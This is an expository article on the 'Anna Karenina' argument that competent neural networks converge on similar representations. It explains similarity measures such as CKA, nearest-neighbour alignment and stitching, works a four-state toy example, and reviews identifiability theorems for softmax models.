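# The Anna Karenina argument that competent models must represent the world alike

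## What does the Anna Karenina argument claim?

The Anna Karenina argument holds that neural networks which perform well at many tasks must represent the world in similar ways, because each task a network has to solve rules out some ways of representing its inputs. A network's representation of an input, such as an image or a sentence, is the vector of its internal activations, with one number per unit. If the argument is right, two capable networks with different designs, training data and random starting points should arrange the same inputs in much the same way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists findings of similar representations across random starts, widths, architectures and training objectives, and even between vision and language models, though it calls the extent of the match with biological brains controversial.

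The name comes from the opening of Leo Tolstoy's novel *Anna Karenina*: "All happy families are alike; each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way." Jared Diamond had already borrowed the line in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) to explain why people have domesticated so few wild animals. A species must be suitable in diet, growth rate, temper and several other respects, and a single failure disqualifies it. Cattle and dogs both meet Diamond's conditions but are not alike in much else. Much of the dispute over neural networks is about whether good networks resemble each other only in what their tasks test, or more widely.

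### Snowflakes and happy families

The line entered the study of neural networks with *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021), which describes two extreme ways that training could turn out. In the "snowflakes" scenario, there are very many good networks, and their internal representations are incompatible even when the networks differ only in their random starting weights. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representation, and better networks have better versions of it. All good vision models would contain curve detectors, for instance, and models trained on more data would have sharper ones. If the second scenario holds, the lower layers of one good network should work in another without much loss of performance, and Bansal and colleagues found that they often do.

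Neither of their two scenarios comes with a reason why it should hold. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a reason why competent models should represent the world alike, which they call the multitask scaling hypothesis. It holds that fewer representations are competent for many tasks than for few, so more general models have fewer possible solutions. They count each training example as a constraint as well as each objective, so more data should reduce the possibilities just as more tasks do. They also regard some common training objectives as many tasks in one, since a language model that learns to predict text, for example, has to handle whatever the text is about. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins had earlier proposed much the same idea, which they called the contravariance principle, to explain why artificial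 networks resemble brains. Huh and colleagues also propose that models become more alike because bigger models are more likely to reach the best available representation (the capacity hypothesis), and because deep networks favour simple fits to their data, more strongly as they get bigger (the simplicity bias hypothesis).

The platonic representation hypothesis, which gives their paper its title, is a stronger claim than any of these. It adds to the Anna Karenina scenario the claim that the shared representation is a statistical model of reality, meaning a representation of the joint distribution of the events in the world that produce the data. The scenario could hold even if this added claim were false. If every good classifier recognised cows by the grass behind them, the classifiers would be alike, but they would share a shortcut. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for one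 narrow purpose may rely on such shortcuts, and they restrict their claim to systems that must do well on many tasks.

### The premises

Two definitions make the argument easier to test. A representation *supports* a task if a specified kind of readout, such as a weighted sum of the activations, can recover the right answers from it. The *solution set* for a list of tasks is all the representations, within a given class of models, that support every task on the list.

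1. Tasks exclude representations. For each task, some representations do not support it.
2. Exclusions accumulate. A model that must do many tasks has to avoid everything that any of them excludes, so the solution set shrinks as the list grows.
3. What remains is alike. The members of the solution set for a long list of tasks differ little from one another.
4. Training finds what remains. Models that people train on many tasks end up in that solution set, or close to it.

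The argument concludes that competent models, trained independently, represent the same inputs alike. The multitask scaling hypothesis covers only the shrinking of the solution set, so this conclusion also needs a claim about *dispersion*, which is how much the members of the set differ from one another. A smaller set is not necessarily less dispersed, since two representations can be very different and infinitely many can differ only negligibly. Whether representations count as similar also depends on the measure used.

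### How researchers measure likeness

Suppose a researcher shows the same n inputs to two networks and records the activations of one layer in each, producing table X for one network and table Y for the other. Each table has one row per input and one column per unit in the layer. There is little point in comparing the tables entry by entry, because there is no reason to expect unit 7 in one network to correspond to unit 7 in the other, and the number of columns may differ.

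One way around this is to compare the relations among the inputs. The *kernel* of a representation f is the table of dot products between the vectors of every pair of inputs, K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩. For n inputs, it has n rows and n columns, whatever the size of the network. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia and treated each picture and its caption as the same input.

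*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, scores how well two kernels agree. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. After shifting every column of X and Y to have mean zero, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ stands for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. By a short piece of algebra, that sum equals the total one gets by multiplying the two kernels entry by entry. The denominator removes the overall scale. What is left is the cosine of the angle between the two centred kernels, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it, and it runs from 0 to 1.

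Rotating a representation, or multiplying all of it by one constant, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes it, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, as wide layers often do, an index unaffected by any invertible linear change cannot distinguish between any two representations with full-rank activations. They also ran a sanity check on ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA picked that layer 99.3% of the time. The best result from canonical correlation analysis, an older method that ignores stretching, was 10.6%.

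CKA can also mislead, because directions along which activations vary a lot dominate the score. Two networks can score as similar because they share a few strong directions, even if their many weak ones have nothing in common. Kornblith and colleagues found that two classifiers trained on a ten-class dataset shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions in their last hidden layer, which had 64 units. CKA also does not separate activations that matter for a task from those that do not. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, although anyone using the representation could discard them. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way destroys the spatial layout but does not change CKA, because a shuffle is a kind of rotation and rotations do not affect the score.

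*Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment* is a more local measure. To compute it, one lists each input's k nearest neighbours in both representations, finds the share of neighbours common to the two lists, and averages that share over the inputs. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 among roughly a thousand inputs. They turned to this measure after CKA had shown only a very weak trend, and they defend the choice by arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important. The score does not measure how far apart distant inputs lie or the order of the neighbours within a list.

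With ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations would share about 1% of them by chance. The vision and language models that Huh and colleagues compared reached a score of 0.16, about sixteen times that level, but more than eight neighbours out of ten still differed. The real chance level is somewhat higher than 1%, because they report the highest score over many pairs of layers. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong alignment with added noise or poor alignment. The score also depends on the size of the test set. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that with k fixed, a larger set of inputs brings the nearest neighbours closer, so the comparison tests finer detail. The same two models can therefore score lower just because the set is larger.

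*Model stitching*, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests whether one network can use another's representation. The experimenter joins the early layers of network B to the late layers of network A with a small new layer, and trains only that layer. The stitching penalty is the combined model's error minus A's own error. The joining layer has to be simple, usually linear, since a powerful one could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network to a trained one and got a high penalty, especially at later layers.

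Stitching ignores whatever A's late layers do not use, including the 1,000 random columns. The result therefore depends on the task and on the direction of the stitch, so B may work inside A even when A does not work inside B. Stitching also reveals little about distances, because the joining layer can rotate and stretch the activations. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports stitches that kept high accuracy while CKA dropped significantly. The reverse can also happen, since a rotation that leaves CKA unchanged may scramble the activations the late layers depend on.

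A *linear probe* tests whether a network's activations carry a quantity that the researcher has chosen. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the method, which freezes the network and trains a linear readout on its activations. Two networks can both pass the same probe and still differ in everything the probe doesn't test. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), Park trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on geometric questions about cities. A probe could recover the cities' coordinates from most of them, but their representations differed substantially in the directions that the probe did not use. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the network itself uses the quantity.

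So it is not surprising that researchers have reached opposite conclusions about similar networks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, tried to match groups of neurons between networks with the same architecture but different random starts, and found very low similarity in almost all convolutional layers. A year later, Kornblith and colleagues used CKA and found clear correspondences between such networks. Researchers now disagree about large models too. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the scores for chance and found that the trend in CKA mostly vanished. They concluded that models converge only in their local neighbourhoods. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction's treatment of a maximum over layers can cause this loss, and that convergence in overall distances remains an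 open question. More generally, they argue that some tests are strictly harder to pass than others. Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on each item's nearest neighbours, but a distortion that preserves the order of distances leaves every neighbour list intact and can still lower CKA.

### Three senses of "alike"

Behind these measures lie at least three different ideas of likeness, and an argument can establish one without the others.

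In the weakest sense, *same information*, two representations are alike if each determines the other through some function, however complicated. This requirement rules out very little. Kornblith and colleagues note that in a network whose layers are all invertible, any two layers carry the same information about the input. The raw pixels would then count as "alike" to the final layer.

A more useful idea is *same linearly readable features*, which means that an invertible linear map, possibly with a shift, turns one representation into the other. Any linear probe that works on one then has a counterpart that works equally well on the other. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes a case close to this. Independently trained transformers learned the same simple random process with nearly unrelated weights, but each contained a three-dimensional core on which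 its accuracy depended. The cores matched almost perfectly under canonical correlation, which disregards stretching, though their geometric coordinates differed.

The third sense is *same geometry*: the distances between inputs agree, up to one overall scale. A CKA of 1 means this. Same geometry implies the same linearly readable features, and those imply the same information, but neither step works backwards. How badly the step from features to geometry can fail is easy to calculate. Take a representation with 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance and make a copy in which one feature is 100 times larger. Any linear readout of the original works on the copy after a change to a single weight, and yet the CKA between the two is about 0.10. (One can ask for more than geometry, too, and require that individual units match. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, call this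 strong alignment, and call agreement up to a linear map and a shift weak alignment.)

If a task counts as supported whenever some linear readout solves it, with weights of any size, then no list of tasks can separate the original from the stretched copy. Excluding representations task by task can then guarantee at most the same linearly readable features, and any agreement in geometry has to come from limits on the readout or from the training process. Kornblith and colleagues give a reason to expect help from training. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, learns fastest along the directions of largest variance, so stretching can affect learning even where it doesn't affect whether the task can be solved. A low CKA between two competent models is therefore weak evidence against the argument, while a high one shows more similarity than the tasks alone required.

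### Which evidence bears on which premise

The premise that tasks exclude representations is hard to deny when the readout is simple. For example, stitching with an untrained network fails. The premise is much weaker when the readout is unrestricted, because a task then excludes only representations that have lost information needed for it. Yamins and Nayebi measure what a task requires of a layer by the smallest number of units whose nonlinear response the layer must use for the network to reach a given accuracy, which rules out any network that uses fewer.

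Adding a task never enlarges the set of solutions, but it shrinks the set only if the task requires something the earlier ones did not. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) contains a theorem that ties convergence to the variety of the tasks, specifically to whether they together span the space of the underlying data representation. On this account, a long list of near-duplicate tasks would do very little to produce convergence.

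The evidence that competent models represent the world alike is mixed. Park found that transformers trained on several tasks about the same cities had more similar representations than transformers trained on one, even when two models had no task in common. This is about the clearest support for the premise. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) reports no consistent rise in CKA as the number of directly related pairs of properties among the training tasks grew. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of the premise for minimal networks, which have no spare units, but the large models people train are generally not minimal.

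Training sometimes fails to find a solution that exists. Networks could not learn one of Park's tasks, deciding whether two line segments cross, on its own, but the same kind of network learned it easily alongside any other task. Training also influences which solution a network settles on. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) describes pairs of networks that learned exactly the same mapping from inputs to outputs. Pairs that started from small random weights ended with matching patterns of similarity between inputs, but pairs that started from large ones did not. The task was identical in both cases, so the match came from the starting weights and the learning process. Bansal and colleagues interpret their own results in a similar way. Oversized networks have exponentially many perfect fits to their training data, and gradient descent appears to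 be biased toward fits with essentially the same internal representations. If they are right, some of the observed similarity between networks would exist even if the tasks had ruled out very few solutions.

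## Does each added task really leave fewer workable representations?

Adding a task can never enlarge the solution set, because the solution set for a list of tasks is an intersection. If S(t) stands for all the representations, within a fixed class of models, that support task t, then

S(t₁, …, tₙ) = S(t₁) ∩ … ∩ S(tₙ)

Each new task adds one more set to the intersection, but the intersection shrinks only if some representation that supports all the earlier tasks fails the new one.

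The multitask scaling hypothesis claims more than this, and Huh and colleagues add that the volume of acceptable representations must shrink in proportion as data and tasks grow. The intersection guarantees only "no more", and it gives no rate. It also applies only when the longer list contains the shorter one, since counting tasks tells us nothing about two unrelated lists. (Cao and Yamins avoid this problem by calling one task harder than another only if everything that solves the harder one also solves the easier one.)

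### A world with four states

Suppose the world has only four possible states, numbered 1 to 4. The crudest way to describe a representation of this world is as a partition of the states, in which two states share a block if the representation gives them the same vector. There are 15 partitions of four states. One merges all the states, one keeps them all separate, four separate one state from the other three, three make two pairs, and six merge one pair and keep the other two states separate.

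If the readout is unrestricted, a partition supports a task as long as no block mixes states that need different answers. Suppose the first task is to tell {1,2} from {3,4}. A partition can merge 1 with 2 or keep them apart, and likewise for 3 and 4, so four of the 15 partitions support the task. The second task is to tell {1,3} from {2,4}. It rules out merging 1 with 2 or 3 with 4, so only the partition that keeps all four states apart remains. The third task, to tell {1,4} from {2,3}, excludes nothing more, because a partition that separates every state supports any task on them.

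So a few tasks can exclude every representation that the full set would. Four states can be divided into two groups in seven ways, and after the first two tasks the other five are redundant. In a world of 1,024 states, ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to tell every state apart, and the rest of the 2¹⁰²³ − 1 possible two-way divisions would exclude nothing more.

A longer list of tasks can also leave more partitions than a shorter one. For example, if the three tasks are to tell state 1 from the rest, state 2 from the rest, and {1,2} from {3,4}, two partitions survive because no task separates 3 from 4. The earlier list of two tasks left only one partition.

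A partition shows which states a representation distinguishes, but not how it arranges them. Comparing partitions therefore tests only whether representations carry the same information, which is how *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines representational similarity. By that definition, the Anna Karenina argument holds completely in this small world, and two tasks are enough.

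### Linear readouts exclude more

The third task does exclude some representations if the readout has to be linear. Let a be the answer to the first task, coded as +1 for states 1 and 2 and −1 for states 3 and 4. Let b be the answer to the second, coded as +1 for states 1 and 3 and −1 for states 2 and 4. A natural representation has two units, one for a and one for b, which puts the four states at the corners of a square. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the two units, adds a constant and uses the sign of the result as its answer.

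Such a readout can easily recover a or b. For the third task, it would have to be positive at states 1 and 4 and negative at states 2 and 3. But 1 and 4 are opposite corners of the square, as are 2 and 3, so the two diagonals cross at the centre. The value of a linear readout at the midpoint of a line is the average of its values at the two ends. The readout would therefore have to be both positive and negative at the centre, which is impossible. (This is the "exclusive or" problem, a standard example of what a linear classifier cannot do.)

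In a flat layout with three states at the corners of a triangle and the fourth in the middle, a linear readout can solve all three pair-against-pair tasks, but it cannot separate the middle state from the other three. No arrangement of four points in a plane allows a linear readout to solve all seven two-way tasks, so a representation that supports all seven linearly must place the states at the corners of a tetrahedron, though perhaps a very lopsided one.

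After that, further tasks cannot rule out any more representations, because a linear readout can assign any values to the four corners of a tetrahedron. An invertible linear map plus a shift can turn any of these tetrahedra into any other. The remaining representations therefore have the same linearly readable features, which is the second sense of "alike", but their tetrahedra can differ in shape.

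### Two competent models with a CKA of 0.02

The first two tasks are enough to show how much the geometry can still vary. Model 1 represents a at scale 1 and b at scale 0.1, while Model 2 does the reverse.

| State | a | b | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | (1, 0.1) | (0.1, 1) |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | (1, −0.1) | (0.1, −1) |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | (−1, 0.1) | (−0.1, 1) |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | (−1, −0.1) | (−0.1, −1) |

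Both models solve both tasks perfectly with linear readouts. To recover b from model 1, for instance, the readout multiplies the second unit by 10. Both models also keep all four states apart, so they belong to the same partition.

To compute their CKA, note that every column already has mean zero. Over the four states, the dot product of a with itself is 4, and so is that of b with itself, while the dot product of a with b is 0. Of the four dot products between a unit of model 1 and a unit of model 2, two are 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and the other two are 0, so the numerator of CKA is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Within model 1, the two units have dot products with themselves of 4 and 0.04, and with each other of 0, which gives √(4² + 0.04²) ≈ 4.0002. Model 2 gives the same number. Therefore

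CKA = 0.32 / (4.0002 × 4.0002) ≈ 0.02

If the weaker feature has scale s instead of 0.1, the same steps give a score of 2s² / (1 + s⁴). This is 0.98 when s is 0.9, but only 0.47 when s is 0.5.

A more general formula from Yamins and Nayebi shows why the score falls so fast. When the features are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to the cosine of the angle between two lists of variances, one for each model. Here the lists are (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1), which are nearly at right angles.

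Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment does no better. With one neighbour per state, the score is zero because every state has a different nearest neighbour in each model. For example, the nearest neighbour of state 1 is state 2 in model 1 and state 3 in model 2. Yet the units of the two models match one to one if each unit can be rescaled separately. Yamins and Nayebi's strong alignment requires only this in networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.

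CKA can also be high when competence differs. Suppose a third model has a single unit that holds a, and nothing that carries b. It cannot do the second task, but its CKA with model 1 is 0.99995. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that the effect on CKA of disturbing one principal component (one of the uncorrelated directions that make up the activations) grows with the square of that component's variance. In model 1, b has a hundredth of the variance of a, so it counts for about a ten-thousandth as much in CKA.

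These results do not depend on the tiny world. In a network with two linear layers, the hidden representation is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, but can give the hidden representation almost any geometry that an invertible linear map can produce. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed such networks and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that networks could have similar representations while computing different functions, and could also compute similar functions with different representations.

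Duplicating features can cause the same problem as rescaling. Yamins and Nayebi construct two networks that compute the same function from the same two features. One holds M copies of the first feature and one of the second, and the other does the opposite. In each, the next layer divides its weight among the copies. The CKA is 2M / (M² + 1), which is again about 0.02 when M is 100 and approaches zero as M grows. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that moving the vector of just one input, in one of two identical representations, can bring CKA almost to zero without making the classes any harder to separate.

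Models 1 and 2 hold the same two features, so if "alike" means having the same linearly readable features, one could reasonably call them alike and say the fault lies with CKA. But Huh and colleagues measure convergence by comparing kernels, and the two models have different kernels. In model 1, states 1 and 2 are close together and states 1 and 3 are far apart, and in model 2 it is the other way round. The tasks alone therefore do not produce convergence in Huh and colleagues' sense.

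### A smaller set can be more dispersed

Dispersion can even rise when a task removes members from the solution set. For example, we can give models 1 and 2 a third unit that holds the product ab at scale 0.1. This product is +1 for states 1 and 4 and −1 for states 2 and 3, so it is the answer to the third task. We can then put these two models in a set with the flat square, which holds only a and b, at scale 1.

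All three models support the first two tasks. If we measure the difference between two models as 1 minus their CKA, models 1 and 2 differ by 0.98 and each differs from the square by about 0.29, so the average over the three pairs is 0.52. When we add the third task, with a linear readout, models 1 and 2 pass because of their extra unit, and the square fails. Only two models remain, but the average difference has risen from 0.52 to 0.98 because the task removed the model that lay between the other two.

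This effect has a limit, because removing members can never raise dispersion as measured by the largest difference in the set. Removing them may not lower it either. Here the largest difference was 0.98 both before and after the third task.

Volume, the measure in Huh and colleagues' description, has a similar weakness, because a set of models can lose all its volume and still contain very different models. Consider all the two-unit models that hold a at scale p and b at scale q, with both scales between 0.1 and 1. They fill a square on a graph of p against q. If some constraint fixes p² + q² at 1.01, only an arc remains, and an arc has no area. But models 1 and 2 are the two ends of that arc, and they are as different as before.

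### What the argument must add

The intersection argument therefore needs further conditions to show that competent models are alike. First, the tasks must be independent, meaning that each one excludes something the others allow. Tasks can look different without being independent, as in the three-task list that never separated state 3 from state 4. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* requires that the tasks together span the space of the underlying data representation. This is hard to check for a real model because nobody has a list of the states of the world to compare the tasks with.

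The readout needs other limits besides being linear. Model 1 passes the second task only because its readout may use a weight of 10. Suppose instead that each task's readout must give at least +1 or at most −1, depending on the correct answer, and that its weight vector can have a length of at most 1. Suppose too that the squared length of the activation vector, averaged over the four states, is at most 2. Then the square is the only representation that works for both of the first two tasks, and it can be rotated but not stretched.

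Let u be the average, over the four states, of each state's activation vector multiplied by its value of a, and let v be the same average using b. The limit on the readout weights means that u and v must each have length at least 1. The average squared length of the activations is at least |u|² + |v|², so the limit of 2 means that both lengths are exactly 1 and the activations have no other components. The four states therefore lie at the points ±u ± v. The required outputs hold at all four points only if u and v are perpendicular, so the points form a square. Any two models that meet these conditions have a CKA of 1.

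Real networks face similar limits. Training commonly penalises large weights. Noise also matters, because an error of 0.01 in the second unit of model 1 becomes an error of 0.1 in the readout of b. Braun and colleagues found that networks robust to noise in their parameters have much less freedom in how they represent things and must use representations specific to the task. They conclude that similar representations reflect computational advantages beyond computing the same function. If so, the similarity between trained networks may come more from the need for robust solutions than from a longer list of tasks.

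Similarity measures can contain an assumption about the readout. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular measures amount to an average, over many possible targets, of how closely the linear readouts from two representations agree. The measures differ in how they penalise the readout's weights. On this view, comparing geometry tests what a readout with limited weights could recover, which is why models 1 and 2 look so different even though an unlimited readout works equally well on both.

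A third requirement is a limited model class that stays fixed as the tasks increase. With the limit of 2 on average squared activation, adding the third task leaves no solution, because three tasks need at least 3. Raising the limit to 3 allows exactly one shape, a regular tetrahedron. But at that limit, the first two tasks alone allow many shapes, such as a rectangle that holds a at scale 1 and b at scale √2. So when people build larger models to do more tasks, they cannot use the intersection argument to determine whether the solution set has shrunk, because the extra capacity admits some representations while the extra tasks exclude others.

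A model's spare capacity may also hold things that no task needs. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) calculates how much irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between two otherwise identical representations. With strong noise in many extra units, the score is at most of the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number of inputs. For two dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.04. Models can also use spare capacity for separate or duplicated parts. A penalty on activity discourages all of these uses, and *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* suggests that such a penalty could help models converge by removing extraneous activity. Identifiability theorems, which prove that a given setup fixes the representation up to some stated kind of change, also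 rely on restricting the class of models.

Finally, training must not favour survivors that are unlike one another. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can fit the same training data and still develop distinct internal representations, so they appeal to the simplicity bias of deep networks. Such a bias can matter more than the size of the solution set. Suppose that models 1 and 2 are the only survivors. If 90% of training runs end at model 1 and the rest at model 2, two runs chosen at random have an average CKA of 0.82. If the runs divide evenly, the average is 0.51, even though the tasks and the solution set are the same.

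A shared bias toward simple solutions would lead all networks to the same workable representations, but what counts as simple may depend on the architecture. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, on three tasks. For each task, the representations clustered by architecture under both CKA and a measure based on canonical correlation, so the kind of stretching that separates models 1 and 2 cannot fully explain the differences.

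## Can it be proved that competent models share a representation?

Researchers have proved that certain kinds of model must share a representation, but each proof assumes more than competence. It may assume that two models give exactly the same probability to every answer, or that training keeps their weights small. Several of these theorems show only that the models have the same linearly readable features. The theorems that show the models have the same geometry rely on limits on the model or on the way it learns, and depend little on the number of tasks.

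### Identifiability

A statistical model is *identifiable* if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same probabilities. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two hidden units and their connections changes the parameters but not the output. Theorists therefore usually ask whether two models that produce the same probabilities must have the same representations *up to* some stated kind of transformation. Two representations related by an invertible linear map are only guaranteed to have the same linearly readable features, while those related by a rotation, a reflection or an overall rescaling also have the same geometry.

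### A proof for models that output probabilities

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result of the linear kind for a large family of models, which includes image classifiers and the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT. A model in this family turns an input x into a representation f(x), which is a vector of M numbers. It also has a vector g(y) of the same length for each possible label y. In a classifier the labels are the classes, and in GPT-2 they are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. The model scores each label by the inner product f(x)·g(y), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

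p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(z))

The sum runs over all the labels z. Now suppose that a second model, with functions f′ and g′ and the same M, gives the same probability to every label on every input. Choose two labels, a and b, and divide the probability of a by the probability of b. The sum cancels, because it is the same for both labels, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

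The left side is the log-odds of a against b. The second model has the same log-odds, so

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x)

This is true for any pair of labels. Choose M pairs, and make the M differences between label vectors the columns of a square matrix, called L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations then become one:

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

If both matrices are invertible, it follows that

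f′(x) = A f(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ

The matrix A is invertible and does not depend on x, so a single linear map turns the first model's representation of every input into the second model's. A similar argument connects g and g′.

The proof works because Lᵀf(x) is a list of M log-odds. Every model that meets the condition on L represents an input by its log-odds, written in some set of linear coordinates, so two models with the same log-odds can differ only in their coordinates. These coordinates can stretch some directions far more than others, so the two four-state models with a CKA of 0.02 would count as equivalent under a theorem of this kind.

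### Labels in the role of tasks

Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that L and L′ be invertible the *diversity condition*. Like the long list of tasks in the Anna Karenina argument, it limits which representations can work. Each pair of labels, a and b, is like a small task of predicting how much more likely a is than b. Each pair puts one linear constraint on the representation, and M independent constraints fix everything except the choice of coordinates.

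If a model has a two-dimensional representation f (M = 2) and only two labels, cat and dog, its behaviour fixes one number for each input, the log-odds of cat against dog, and leaves the rest of f unconstrained. Adding the label horse fixes a second log-odds. Unless the three label vectors lie on one line, f is then fixed up to a linear map. A fourth label restricts its own vector but does not constrain f any further. In general, fixing an M-dimensional representation this way requires at least M + 1 classes.

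Diversity therefore depends on the number of labels relative to the width of the representation. GPT-2 has more than enough labels, since its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and its representation has far fewer dimensions. A ten-class classifier with 64 units in its last hidden layer has too few, because ten labels give at most nine independent differences. Kornblith and colleagues' classifiers of this size shared about ten dimensions, which roughly matches that limit.

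There must be enough labels, and their vectors must also point in enough different directions. Roeder and colleagues consider this second requirement mild, since randomly chosen vectors meet it with probability one. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) dropped it and worked out what language models with identical output probabilities must still have in common. They studied regularities such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" running parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, such a regularity appears either in all models with the same probabilities or in none.

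The comparison between labels and tasks is limited because a model needs only the right answers to be competent, whereas this theorem applies only if two models also agree on the probability of every wrong answer. The usual reason to expect this agreement is that both models match the true probabilities, which would require unlimited data and perfect training.

Some theorems deal with separate tasks directly. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, which supplied the spanning condition in the last section, proves that any optimal estimator for its set of classification tasks must encode an estimate of the underlying state, even when the measurements are noisy. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) considers many linear prediction tasks that all depend on the same few directions in the input. The averages of input times target within each task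 together identify those directions up to rotation, although the average over all the tasks is zero and so gives no information about them.

The same set of source tasks may also be diverse for one target task but not for another. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) defines source tasks as diverse for a given target if any representation that nearly fits them also nearly fits the target. The form of the tasks can matter as well as their variety. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) shows that when each task uses only a few of the underlying features, the optimal representation must be disentangled, with separate features for separate factors. This conclusion is stronger than linear equivalence, but the theorem assumes infinitely many tasks.

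### Nearly equal outputs, unrelated representations

Trained models never match each other exactly, so it matters whether the linear theorem survives small differences. The early evidence was encouraging. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of networks to sort points in a plane into 18 classes, and the canonical correlation between their representations rose to its maximum. They also trained networks to match the top and bottom halves of small photographs. These networks became more alike with more data, with longer training, and as the number of hidden units grew from 64 to 8,192. In four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were much more correlated than earlier ones, which the theorem does not cover. (Strictly, it does not cover the last layers either, because the four models have representations of different widths.)

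But in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models in this family can have output probabilities as close as one likes and still have representations that are far from linearly related. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference between two models' log-probabilities, with each label weighted by its probability in the first model.

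The construction begins with a model whose label vectors all have length ρ and point in different directions. Each input's representation lies closest in angle to the vector of its correct label. The second model shuffles which label gets which direction and moves the inputs so that each is still closest to its own label. Both models give the correct label the highest probability, but their clusters of inputs are in a different order. As ρ grows, each model puts nearly all its probability on the correct label and the KL divergence between them approaches zero, while the representations do not change. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, and the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

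Two models can make nearly identical predictions and still differ greatly in their log-odds between unlikely labels. Suppose both look at a picture of a cat and give "cat" a probability of about 0.9999. One gives "truck" a probability of 10⁻⁴ and "ship" 10⁻⁶, and the other swaps those two probabilities. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.0005, but the log-odds of truck against ship are +4.6 in one model and −4.6 in the other. The linear theorem relies on those log-odds, but they barely affect the KL divergence because it weights each label by its probability.

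In this family, competence therefore does not guarantee a shared representation, however many labels there are. If each input has one correct label, two models can both reach an arbitrarily small training loss even though no linear map connects their representations. This is a counterexample to the strict form of the Anna Karenina argument, but it shows only that such models exist, and training may rarely find them.

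Nielsen and colleagues found a milder case among trained networks. They trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well but did not assign nearly equal probabilities. Two dimensions also leave few ways to avoid arranging ten classes in an arbitrary order, and a wider representation might not have this problem.

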